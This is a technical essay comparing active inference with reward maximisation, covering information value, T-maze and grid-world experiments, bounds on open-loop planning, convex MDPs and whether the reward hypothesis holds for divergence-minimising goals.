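Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, reach a more favourable result in a different setting, where an agent makes one query at a time to find the best point of an unknown smooth function. The agent chooses the query with the highest score, defined as w times the expected information gain minus an estimate of the *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible outcome. They require w to be large enough that the highest score is at least zero, so the chosen query's estimated regret is at most w times its expected information gain. A given number of queries can provide only a limited amount of information, which limits the total regret.

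This condition favours moving away from the zero-temperature limit, because w corresponds to 1/β, which goes to zero in that limit. It can also be hard to meet. As the agent learns, further queries provide less information, so w may have to rise unless the estimated regret falls just as quickly. Li and colleagues' bound also includes the accumulated difference between estimated and true regret. If the difference per query stays constant, the bound grows in proportion to the number of queries and doesn't guarantee good performance.

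An agent can avoid some of these problems by including its own future learning in the plan. Friston and colleagues note that sophisticated inference in the zero-temperature limit recovers *Bayes-adaptive* reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries an uncertain action when what it might learn is worth the cost. Such an agent maximises expected reward under its prior. It may still give up on the best action after bad luck, if its prior makes further trials look like a poor investment. (*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) treats expected free energy as an approximation to this kind of planning.)

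Inexact beliefs can also prevent the agent from maximising expected reward. Suppose that, for every plan, the probability that the agent's forecast of the path gives to any event is wrong by at most ε. Its estimate of each plan's expected reward is then off by at most ε times the range of possible rewards, so in the zero-temperature limit it can lose up to twice that amount compared with the best plan. A larger β doesn't reduce this loss. If the agent believes the sign behind L is right 90 per cent of the time when the true figure is 60 per cent, it chooses L and loses 0.1 in expected reward at every β.

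Da Costa and colleagues accept that the published form of sophisticated inference doesn't generally perform exact inference, but they still expect it to far outperform the standard scheme on most reward tasks. Sophisticated inference did so in Nuijten and de Vries's maze experiment, but they designed the maze so that an agent can succeed only by reacting to what it finds.

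## Seeking information for its own sake or for reward

An agent that minimises expected free energy values information gain for its own sake. A reward maximiser has no term for information gain in its objective, but it will still give up some immediate reward for information that will improve a later choice. Papers on active inference often conclude instead that a reward maximiser has no reason to find anything out.

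### What information is worth to a reward maximiser

Howard's information value theory of 1966 measures this worth by the reward a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved. The version for imperfect information compares the best choice after an observation with the best choice without one:

value = Σ P(o) max over a of Σ b(s | o) R(s, a) − max over a of Σ b(s) R(s, a)

Here b(s) is the agent's belief about the state, b(s | o) is its belief after observing o, and R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s. The value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the observation.

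Take the walker from the first section, who gets 6 with an umbrella in any weather, 10 without one if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The chance of rain is 30 per cent, so the walker leaves the umbrella at home and expects 7. Before leaving, the walker can look at a forecast:

| Forecast is right | Information gain | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.017 | 0 |
| 80% of the time | 0.164 | 0.88 |
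| Always | 0.611 | 1.80 |

The weakest forecast gives some information but has no value, because it never changes what the walker does. Even after it predicts rain, the chance of rain is only 39 per cent, and going without the umbrella is still worth 6.09. The other two forecasts have value because they sometimes change the walker's decision.

Scaling the utilities also changes a forecast's value without changing its information gain. If every utility in the example were ten times larger, the perfect forecast would be worth 18 instead of 1.8, but its information gain would still be 0.611 nats.

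### The T-maze

The usual test of information-seeking is a version of the three-armed game described earlier, set in a T-shaped maze. A mouse starts at the centre and has two moves. There is cheese in either the left or the right arm, and the mouse can't leave either of these arms once it enters. A cue in the lower arm shows where the cheese is.

In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) ran three simulated agents through 50 trials of this maze. Finding the cheese had a utility of 6, missing it −6, and everything else 0. The agents knew that the arm with the cheese would deliver it 98 per cent of the time.

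The agent that minimised expected free energy went to the cue and then to the cheese on every trial. The agent that maximised only information gain also went to the cue, but then stayed there or returned to the centre, because it had nothing left to learn. The agent that maximised expected utility was as likely to begin by waiting at the centre as by visiting the cue. It used what it saw if it happened to visit the cue, and otherwise could only guess. Sajid and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility produces purely exploitative behaviour.

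Kuhn objects that an expected-utility agent should compare whole strategies. In the earlier game, with payoffs of 1 and −1, gambling is worth 0 and checking first is worth 1. With the simulation's utilities, gambling is still worth 0 and going to the cue first is worth 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76. An expected-utility agent that can choose between these strategies therefore goes to the cue, even without curiosity.

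Kuhn is right, and the list of plans in the simulation explains the different result. Each agent chose among ten fixed sequences, such as "cue, then left" and "cue, then right". The list had no plan to visit the cue and then go to whichever arm it showed. All ten sequences have an expected utility of exactly 0, so the agent had no reason to prefer one to another. (Four of them start by waiting at the centre, four start at the cue and two start in an arm. This may be why the agent divided its first moves evenly between the centre and the cue.)

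The active inference agent had the same ten plans, and its information term made up for the missing one. The cue settles an even question, so it yields ln 2 = 0.693 nats. An arm yields 0.595, because it is slightly unreliable. The standard scheme doesn't update its beliefs along an imagined plan, so it counts the same information again at the second step:

| Plan | Expected utility | Information gain |
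|---|---|---|
| Cue, then stay at the cue | 0 | 1.386 |
| Cue, then left | 0 | 1.288 |
| Left, then stay there | 0 | 1.190 |
| Cue, then back to the centre | 0 | 0.693 |
| Stay at the centre throughout | 0 | 0 |

The agent's best plan at the start doesn't include eating any cheese. Once it reaches the cue, it has nothing more to learn there, so it plans again and goes to the right arm. It behaves well without having planned to use the cue.

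This can fail, because the bonus for information doesn't depend on what the information can be used for. Suppose the mouse also finds crumbs worth 1 for every step it spends at the centre. Staying there scores 2, while the best plan that starts at the cue scores 1.693, with 0.693 from the cue's information and 1 from one step of crumbs. The active inference agent therefore stays at the centre and earns 2, when it could have earned 5.76 by following the cue. Raising the stakes to 60 and −60 doesn't change its choice, because every fixed sequence through an arm still averages 0 there and the cue still yields 0.693 nats. An expected-utility agent that can plan to follow the cue visits it in both cases, as does an agent using sophisticated inference.

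### Arms the mouse can leave

Kuhn also considers a version, taken from a later active inference paper, in which the mouse can leave an arm and correct a mistake. Each of its two steps can now earn 1 or −1. A mouse that goes straight to an arm earns 1 + 1 = 2 if it guesses right and −1 + 1 = 0 if it guesses wrong and then switches, for an average of 1. Checking the cue first earns 0 + 1 = 1 for certain. An agent that cares only about the average total is therefore indifferent between the two strategies.

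The agent's attitude to risk breaks the tie. If the utility of a total R is R^c, gambling has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2^c and checking has a utility of 1. With c = 0.5, the agent is risk-averse and checks, because the expected utility of gambling is 0.707. With c = 2, that expected utility rises to 2, so the agent gambles.

This version shows little about curiosity, since the first arm reveals the location of the reward just as the cue does. If both are equally reliable, either first move yields 0.693 nats, so the information term doesn't break the tie either. The tie holds only when the penalty for a wrong arm, L, is 1. Gambling is worth 1.5 − 0.5L and checking the cue is worth 1, so a risk-neutral agent checks whenever L is more than 1. At L = 2, for example, gambling is worth 0.5.

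### Planning with beliefs that will change

Ran Wei, in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, separates what an agent values from how it predicts its own beliefs. The tool is a *belief MDP*, an MDP whose states are the agent's possible beliefs about the world. An agent that maximises reward exactly in a POMDP satisfies

V(b) = max over a of [R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′)]

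V(b) is the value of holding belief b, and R(b, a) is the average reward for action a under that belief. The discount factor γ is below 1, and b′ is the belief after a Bayesian update on action a and observation o. Wei calls this agent's policy *Bayes-optimal*. An *open-loop* planner replaces b′ with the belief it can predict without seeing o, so its plan can't depend on what it will observe. It may still update its beliefs when real observations arrive.

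Four agents result from combining two kinds of reward with two ways of predicting beliefs:

| Agent | What it adds up at each step | Beliefs within a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Reward | Updated on each observation |
| Open-loop | Reward | Not updated |
| Standard expected free energy | Reward plus information gain | Not updated |
| Sophisticated inference | Reward plus information gain | Updated on each observation |

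Kuhn's agent belongs in the first row, and the expected-utility agent in the T-maze simulation belongs in the second. Sajid and colleagues therefore compared the second and third rows, so their comparison tests the information term only among agents that can't plan to react.

Wei proves that the Bayes-optimal value is never below the open-loop value. If R_max is the largest absolute reward, the benefit of updating on the next observation is at most R_max/(1 − γ) times the square root of twice the information gain. An observation that carries very little information therefore can't be worth much. The benefit has no matching lower limit, as the 60 per cent forecast shows.

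The main theorem bounds how much reward the open-loop and standard expected free energy agents lose compared with the Bayes-optimal one. Let g be the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy. Let C be the largest factor by which either agent visits any combination of belief and action more often than the Bayes-optimal agent does; it is at least 1. Both bounds contain the same allowance for poorly chosen actions, plus

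open-loop: (C + 1) γ R_max g / (1 − γ)²

expected free energy: the same amount, minus (C + 1) g / (1 − γ)

Wei concludes that expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, because the information term closes part of the gap between open-loop planning and that policy. The argument is convincing about the direction of this correction, since an open-loop planner undervalues observations and a bonus for information makes it seek more of them.

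The theorem is weaker than this suggests. It requires every action to bring at least 2 nats of information, whatever belief the agents have reached. A cue with two possible readings brings at most 0.693 nats, so the theorem doesn't cover the T-maze. An action must have at least eight possible observations to bring 2 nats, and the agent must never run out of things to learn, which excludes any maze with a fixed hidden layout. Wei also assumes part of the conclusion, namely that the expected free energy agent's choices are, in one respect, no worse than the open-loop agent's.

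Even when the conditions hold, the bounds can be too loose to be useful. If rewards lie between −3 and 0, γ is 0.9, C is 1 and g is 2, no agent can lose more than 30, but the two bounds are at least 1,080 and 1,040. An agent with a lower upper bound also doesn't necessarily lose less. Wei describes the assumptions and the bounds as conservative, and expects all three agents to behave similarly in many easier problems, where uncertainty soon disappears.

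An agent using sophisticated inference already plans to use what it will observe, so it doesn't need the information term to earn reward. Suppose someone tosses a coin on a table every minute, and the agent's model includes which side is up. Each look after a new toss yields 0.693 nats, however many tosses the agent has already seen. With β = 1, the agent would give up as much as 0.693 units of reward for each look, while a reward maximiser with no use for the coin would give up none.

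Wei's remedy is to raise the weight of reward, β, until reward outweighs the available information. This works for sophisticated inference, which Da Costa and colleagues showed maximises reward in the zero-temperature limit. In the standard scheme, however, it also removes the information bonus that compensates for open-loop planning. In the maze with crumbs, a higher β only makes the mouse more certain to stay at the centre.

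### Three grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues made a larger comparison of five planners in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, running each planner for 1,000 episodes in each of three grid worlds. The layout was hidden, and the agent could use a step for sensing.

- **Frozen Lake** is a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with two holes. The agent knows only that the layout is one of 15, and its readings of distant squares are unreliable. A scan makes all its readings almost perfect for the rest of the episode.
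- **RockSample** has three rocks on a four-by-four grid, each equally likely to be good or bad. Sampling a good rock earns 2, sampling a bad one costs 3, and leaving the grid earns 1. The agent can check a rock at any distance, but the reading is certain to be right only when it stands on the rock.
- **Wumpus World** hides four pits, a monster and some gold on a five-by-five grid, in one of 25 layouts. Faint signals tell the agent that a danger is nearby, but not on which side. A scan sharpens these signals for a single step.

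The planners differ in the entropy corrections described earlier. The fourth uses epistemic priors but leaves out novelty, the information gain about the layout.

| Planner | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Cross-entropy planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
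| Epistemic priors without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The novelty term made no measurable difference in Frozen Lake. A scan there improves every later reading, so the ambiguity term already favours scanning. In the other two worlds, a sensing action improves only one observation, so the ambiguity term gives the agent little reason to sense, and only the planner with the novelty term did well.

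None of the five weaker planners could plan to use a reading. In each, a planned action depends on the agent's position and, where there is one, its scanning mode, while the belief about the layout stays fixed throughout planning. A planner can replan after a real reading, but it can't evaluate a plan such as "check this rock, and sample it if it is good". The first four planners therefore calculated no benefit from checking. Sampling an unchecked rock loses 0.5 on average, so they walked straight to the exit and received a reward of 1.

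The calculation is different for a reward maximiser that plans over its future beliefs. Without a reading, it does best to leave a rock alone, which earns 0. With a perfect reading, it samples the rock only if it is good, which earns 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average. Checking each of the three rocks at close range is therefore worth 1, and the exit brings the total to 4. No agent can expect more than 4, because the best it can do is take every good rock and avoid every bad one. The active inference agent found 98.7 per cent of the good rocks, and its average of 4.01 equals that maximum within sampling error. Exact reward maximisation would have done at least as well, so the gap between 4.01 and 1.00 comes from open-loop planning, not from maximising reward.

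The other two worlds don't allow such a simple calculation, and Nuijten and colleagues didn't run an exact POMDP planner for comparison. It is therefore unclear how far 40.7 per cent in Wumpus World is from the best possible result.

The tests do show that the information term is a good substitute for planning over beliefs, which can take a great deal of computation. In RockSample, each of the three checks has two possible readings, and the other six actions give no reading about the rocks, so every step has 12 branches. A naive search over the 12 steps that the agents looked ahead would cover about 9 trillion paths. Better methods exist for a problem this small, and the 2004 paper that Nuijten and colleagues cite for RockSample is about solving POMDPs. Larger problems require an approximation, and a bonus for information is one of those that need less computation.

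### Agents that learn their own model

In the mazes and grid worlds, the designer supplied almost the whole model. Two 2026 papers tested active inference on control tasks where the agent must learn much more, but only one is relevant to the information term.

Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Active Inference*, extended *distributional reinforcement learning*, in which an agent predicts the whole distribution of its future reward instead of only the average. Their method adds a learned encoding of states and actions, and an uncertain estimate of the spread around each prediction. They tested it on 19 simulated control tasks and ranked it against other methods in every run. The closest comparison is DTD3, which is the same method without the active inference part. The table gives average ranks for final performance, with 1 the best possible:

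| Tasks | Distributional active inference | DTD3 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with soft robots | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Seven with jointed robots | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Five of the latter, from camera images | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

Ranks don't show how large the differences were. The results also don't test information-seeking, because the method has no expected free energy and no separate term for information gain. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the epistemic part is implicit in the uncertainty about the spread. Their agent picks actions for their expected return and explores by adding noise to the actions it chooses.

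The encoding is a more likely source of the improvement. In a further test on a grid, the agent saw two coordinates, but the rewards depended on a single hidden combination of them. The new method kept finding the best state as the distance to it grew, while ordinary distributional learning and a method that learns a model of the world failed. When no single combination determined the rewards, the new method performed about as well as ordinary distributional learning.

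Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, tested the information term directly. Their agent starts with no data and learns a neural network model of how its actions change the world. It is uncertain only about the last layer of weights, so it can calculate the information gain exactly. For a step with features φ, the gain about the dynamics is

(d/2) ln(1 + φᵀSφ)

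where d is the number of dimensions of the hidden state. The matrix S shrinks in the directions that past data cover, so the gain is largest where the agent has least experience.

The four tasks are to swing a pendulum upright, drive an underpowered car up a hill, swing the tip of a two-jointed arm (the acrobot) above a line, and balance a pole on a cart. The reward is constant except near the goal. The table shows the share of time spent at the goal in the tenth episode, averaged over ten runs:

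| Agent | Pendulum | Mountain car | Acrobot | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 75% | 38% | 21% | 89% |
| Same agent, no information terms | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| PETS | 0% | 0% | 3% | 42% |
| PETS with an exploration bonus | 27% | 33% | 13% | 42% |
| MBPO | 23% | 21% | 2% | 30% |
| SAC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Random actions | 3% | 32% | 3% | 5% |

PETS plans with a group of learned models and, in its usual form, doesn't reward exploration. MBPO trains a policy partly on experience simulated by its models, and SAC learns a policy from real experience alone. Ten episodes contain at most 5,000 steps, and Nuijten and de Vries didn't expect SAC to succeed with so little data.

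The first two rows give the clearest evidence, because their agents differ only in the information terms. An agent without those terms rates every plan equally until the goal comes within its planning range, so it stays near its starting point. It visited 26 per cent of the possible states in the pendulum task, compared with 58 per cent for the full agent, and 0.2 per cent in the acrobot task, compared with 17 per cent. The cart-pole task is different because even random movements often swing the pole upright, so the agent comes across the goal without seeking it.

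The comparison with PETS is harder to interpret because the two agents also differ in their models and in how they search for plans. The mountain car task barely distinguishes the full agent from random behaviour, because a car can get stuck inside the goal region. Nuijten and de Vries also changed their measure after the runs. By the original measure, the number of successful runs, the advantage over PETS with a bonus is significant for the mountain car but not for the acrobot.

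As in the grid worlds, the agent without information terms kept its beliefs about the model fixed while planning, so it could not value an experiment. A Bayes-adaptive reward maximiser could, but nobody can compute its plan exactly for a neural network with thousands of uncertain weights. So here the information term lets the agent value experiments, which feasible reward maximisation does not.

The designer still has to set the value of information by choosing the scale of the preference. Nuijten and de Vries made the goal about 7 nats better than anywhere else, and the same setting worked for all four tasks. On the three tasks where they varied it, the agent also succeeded in every run with a preference ten times weaker. The best bonus for PETS, by contrast, ranged from 0 for the cart-pole to 10 for the pendulum. Nuijten and de Vries expect the right scale to change in larger problems,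 because the information gains grow with the number of dimensions and the preference doesn't.

The planner also has the flaw that made the T-maze agent count its cue twice. It adds up the information gain at each step under the same beliefs, so when a plan stays in one unfamiliar region, the planner counts the same information repeatedly. Nuijten and de Vries expect an agent to explore more efficiently if it scores the information from the whole path at once, but they haven't yet built such an agent.

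## Why no fixed reward reproduces a divergence in general

For some targets, a designer can make an ordinary reward maximiser behave like a divergence minimiser by choosing its reward well, but for many others no fixed reward produces the same behaviour. A choice between two rooms shows why.

### The even split

An agent enters either a left room or a right room, and its target gives each a probability of one half. Let q be the probability that it goes left. If the rooms pay r_L and r_R, the expected reward is

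q r_L + (1 − q) r_R

This is a straight line in q, so unless it is flat, its highest point is at one end. The divergence from the target, ln 2 − H(q), is a curve with its lowest point in the middle:

| Probability of going left | Expected reward if only the left room pays 1 | Expected reward if both rooms pay 1 | Divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.131 |
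| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.693 |

The even split is optimal only when the rewards are equal, and then every other policy is optimal too.

For longer problems the useful quantity is a policy's *occupancy*, d_t(s, a), the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t. The expected cumulative reward is

Σ r(s, a) d_t(s, a)

summed over states, actions and times. It is linear in the occupancy, so an even mixture of two occupancies earns the average of what each earns alone. A KL divergence to a fixed target is *convex* instead. The mixture's divergence is at most the average of the two separate divergences, and often lower. Always going left and always going right each have a divergence of 0.693, but the even mixture of the two has none.

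*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some convex objectives no fixed reward has the same set of optimal occupancies. The proof relies on the fact that every fixed reward has at least one optimal deterministic policy, whereas if the objective is to spread visits as evenly as possible, there are problems in which some stochastic policy does better than every deterministic one.

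A fixed reward can still produce the same behaviour as minimising a divergence when the target is unattainable. Suppose the target is for a room to be warm 80 per cent of the time, but the heater can keep it warm at most 60 per cent of the time. An agent that minimises the divergence then heats the room as much as it can, and so does an agent with a fixed reward for warmth.

### Rewards that change with the policy

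A *convex MDP* is an MDP in which the agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy. An ordinary MDP is the special case where the function is linear. Other examples are imitation, where the agent matches an expert's occupancy, and pure exploration, where it maximises the entropy of its own occupancy.

Such a problem has no single reward, but it does have a reward for each policy. If the probability d(s) of visiting state s rises slightly, the divergence changes at a rate of ln d(s) − ln τ(s) + 1. The agent can therefore lower its divergence by pursuing the reward

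r(s) = ln τ(s) − ln d(s) − 1

which is high for states that the agent visits less often than the target requires. If the agent goes left 90 per cent of the time, the left room pays ln(0.5/0.9) − 1 = −1.588 and the right room pays ln(0.5/0.1) − 1 = 0.609, so it should go right more often. At the even split both rooms pay −1. If the designer froze the reward there, the agent would have no reason to stick to the split.

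Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, used rewards of this kind to make an agent explore without any task. Their method also covers a KL divergence to a given target. It estimates the occupancy of the agent's current behaviour, computes the reward, finds a policy that maximises it, and adds that policy to a mixture with a small weight. Then it repeats the process. At the start of each life, the agent draws one policy from the mixture and keeps to it. (Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, they add a small constant inside it.)

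They mix whole policies because the divergence is convex in the occupancy but not in the action probabilities. For example, an agent first goes to A or B. From A it can reach X or Y, and from B it can reach Y or Z.

| Policy | Goes to A | From A, chooses X | From B, chooses Z | Ends at X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Second | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
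| Average of their action probabilities | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 |

The spread stays even if the agent picks one of the two policies at random and follows it to the end, but not if it averages their action probabilities.

In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) applied the same reward to larger problems, using a learned model of how often the agent visits each state. They write that maximising this reward "is not a RL problem", because the reward depends on the policy. Without the term −ln d(s), the agent settles on the target's most probable state, as it does under evidence objectives. Lee and colleagues also explain a weakness of agents that seek out whatever they predict badly. These agents do something close to matching a uniform target, but they don't average over their past policies, so their behaviour keeps shifting and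 no single policy explores well.

Zahavy and colleagues generalise these methods as a game in which one player sets the reward from the occupancies so far and the other maximises it. In the two-room example, the second player goes left in the first round. The right room then has the higher reward, so the player goes right in the second round, after which the rewards are equal again. If it goes left whenever the rewards are equal, 6/11 (0.545) of its visits after 11 rounds are to the left room, and the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. Each policy is deterministic, and only the average of the policies solves the problem. With suitable algorithms for both players, this average comes within O(1/√K) of the best possible value after K rounds.

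The paper's title is therefore true in a limited sense. A reward maximiser is enough as a component, provided that something else tracks the states it visits and keeps changing the reward. The target stays fixed here, whereas plain expected reward fitted the framework earlier only with a target that changed with the policy.

Some of the objectives in Hafner and colleagues' survey fall outside this class. As Zahavy and colleagues point out, DIAYN, a method for discovering skills, *maximises* the divergence between each skill's occupancy and the average occupancy across skills. Maximising a convex function is not a convex problem, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

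### Expected free energy as a convex MDP

Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, extend the result to active inference. Their agent has a fixed model of the world and chooses a policy that responds to its estimate of the state. Let ρ_t(s) be the probability that the policy leads to state s at time t. The expected free energy is then

G = Σ [Σ ρ_t(s) c(s) − H(ρ_t)]

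where the outer sum runs over time and c(s) = −E[ln p̃(s, o)], averaged over the observations that state s produces. If the target has an accurate likelihood, c(s) is −ln p̃(s) plus the ambiguity of the state. Preferences and ambiguity are therefore linear in the occupancy, and the entropy of the states is the only curved term. Since entropy is concave, subtracting it makes G convex.

In that form of G, the preferences are over states. The form with risk over observations plus ambiguity is also convex, because the distribution of observations is linear in the distribution of states. The curved term in this second form is the entropy of observations.

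The result depends on how expected free energy is defined. Milosevic and colleagues measure the entropy over everything the policy might do, including its own random choices. Sophisticated inference instead measures risk separately for each action in each state. When the dynamics are known and the states are visible, this amounts to backward induction on an altered reward, as in the earlier bound on lost reward, so a fixed reward does reproduce this well-known version of active inference.

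To solve the convex version, Milosevic and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy forward through the model to find ρ_t(s) at every time.
2. Compute the reward for each action, which is the average of −c(s′) − ln ρ_{t+1}(s′) − 1 over the next states s′.
3. Work backwards from the last step, calculating the value Q of each action, and multiply its old probability by exp(ηQ), where η is the step size. Then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

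The last step is *soft* reinforcement learning, since it shifts the policy towards better actions without switching to the best one outright. In the two-room example, each round raises the odds of going left to the power 1 − η. Starting from 90 per cent left:

| Step size η | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 63% | 57% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 10% |

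A step size of 2 makes the agent overcorrect forever, because each new reward is based on the last policy's excess. Milosevic and colleagues prove that with η = 2/(T(T + 1)), where T is the number of steps in a plan, the best policy found in K rounds comes within O(1/K) of the lowest possible G. The proof assumes that every transition in the model has some positive probability. For T = 1 the formula gives η = 1, which solves the example in one round. For longer plans the formula is very conservative. At T = 12, the horizon of their first experiment, it gives 0.013, but they used 0.05.

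That experiment used a five-by-five grid with preferences that fall off with distance from a goal. The new algorithm reached a lower expected free energy than ordinary gradient descent, and the agent spread its visits across the grid. With the same algorithm minus the entropy term, the agent took the direct route to the goal. The grid was deterministic, which violates the proof's assumptions, but the error still fell at about the predicted rate.

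In a second experiment, on a slippery ten-by-ten grid, the agent had to learn how its actions moved it. After 2,500 steps, the average total-variation error in its learned transition probabilities was 0.126, compared with 0.248 for gradient descent and 0.691 for the version without the entropy term. The last comparison is weak evidence about reward maximisation, because the preferences were flat, so that agent had nothing to pursue. The comparison with gradient descent is more useful, since both agents had the same objective.

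Once the agent refits its model to its own experience, the reward also depends on the policy through the data the policy collects. Milosevic and colleagues prove that if the model responds smoothly to changes in the policy, at least one policy would stay unchanged after another round of refitting and updating. They leave open whether the agent will reach such a policy and whether it is stable.

### The reward hypothesis

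These results seem to contradict a founding claim of reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must also reject goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. The even split raises a different difficulty, because a divergence makes all distributions comparable on a single scale.

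Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis for *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action or on a single transition. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of paths. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

In the clearest example from Abel and colleagues, an agent passes through two states and must choose action 1 in one and action 2 in the other, in either order. If both orders earn the highest reward, then both actions must be optimal in each state, so choosing action 1 twice also earns the highest reward. They also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists. When they ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, nearly every setting they tried included some sets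 that no reward could express.

Their proofs cover only deterministic policies, which excludes the even split. They cite Hafner and colleagues' target distributions as a more general kind of task, which they leave for later work. But the reason for failure is similar, since a reward that makes a mixture optimal also makes each policy in the mixture optimal.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) asked what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done. Their main theorem states that a Markov reward, with a discount that may depend on the transition, can represent the preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth, on delay, requires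 that putting the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1.

The two-action task breaks the fifth axiom. The agent should prefer action 2 after action 1, and action 1 after action 2. Its earlier experience therefore reverses its preference, which no such factor can do. The even split breaks independence, one of the other four axioms, because the agent ranks a mixture of two equally good options above either option alone.

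### Adding history to the state

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the state was too small. Bowling and colleagues show that a reward based on the whole history can represent any preference that satisfies the first four axioms. The reward for each new experience is the utility of the history after that experience minus the utility of the history before it, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

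This works for many goals. Abel and colleagues mention an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward based only on its position can express this goal. If the state also includes the previous move, a reward of 1 for repeating it is enough.

Bowling and colleagues give a similar example involving risk. An agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received. To do this, it must remember the first payment, which it can do if that payment is added to the state.

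Adding the history to the state doesn't help with the even split, because the agent chooses only once and its history is empty. It doesn't help in longer problems either, because expected reward is also linear in the probabilities of whole histories. Milosevic and colleagues work through this case for active inference and find that adding the history to the state gives another convex MDP, not an ordinary one. The target specifies how often each history should occur, and no single history contains that information.

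One way around this is to reward something the agent can't keep track of. Suppose the agent makes the choice twice, with no memory and no clock, and earns 1 if it visits both rooms. It has to use the same probability q of going left both times, so its expected reward is 2q(1 − q), which peaks only at one half. Adding a reward of 0.65 for two left visits moves the peak to 0.74. Bowling and colleagues' framework does allow for a designer who observes more than the agent. But the method relies on the agent's ignorance, since with a memory it would visit each room once and earn 1 every time.

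### One life or many

That agent with a memory also matches the target, in another sense. It spends exactly half of each life in each room. Whether the target concerns the frequencies within one life or the probabilities across many makes no difference to a reward maximiser. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the average of a linear function over many lives equals the function of the average life. For a convex function F and the visiting frequencies d of a single life, there is only an inequality:

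F(E[d]) ≤ E[F(d)]

The left side judges the average over infinitely many lives, and the right side judges each life separately and then averages the results.

Suppose an agent lives for two days and starts each day in a hallway between the rooms. Four behaviours split their visits evenly on average, but their divergences depend on what the target describes. In the last column, the target assigns a probability of one quarter to each of the four possible sequences of rooms.

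| Behaviour | Both days pooled, across lives | Each day separately, across lives | Within a life, on average | Whole sequences, across lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once and keep to that room | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Toss a coin each morning | 0 | 0 | 0.347 | 0 |
| Left, then right | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Toss a coin for the first room, then take the other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

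Lee and colleagues match frequencies pooled across time steps, while Milosevic and colleagues match the frequencies at each time step separately. The joint divergence can cover whole sequences of inputs. A designer who asks only for "half the time in each room" has not specified which of these the agent should match.

The methods based on mixtures can also produce the first row. Their policies are "always left" and "always right", and the agent draws one of them at the start of its life. The match across lives is perfect, but within each life the agent sees only one room, however many days pass. If the agent instead tosses a coin each morning, the average divergence within a life is about 1/(2n) after n days, or 0.005 after a hundred.

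Mutti and colleagues study cases where only one run counts, such as a trading strategy that a firm uses once or a robot deployed in the real world after training in a simulator. They show that if an agent is optimised for the average over infinitely many runs but judged on n runs, the resulting loss is at most proportional to 1/√n. This bound requires an objective whose slope is limited, a condition the KL divergence doesn't strictly meet near zero probability. In practice, the loss can still be largest when n is 1.

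For targets within a life, enlarging the state works. The objective is an average of a number that each history determines, so a designer can give that number as a reward at the end. In the example, a reward of 1 for visiting both rooms is enough, and "left, then right" is one of the best policies, so the agent doesn't need a coin. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) prove in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* that a deterministic policy with access to the history is always sufficient for making visits as even as possible within a life. Policies that see only the present state can do worse. For instance, if chance decides the first room, the agent has to remember it to choose the other.

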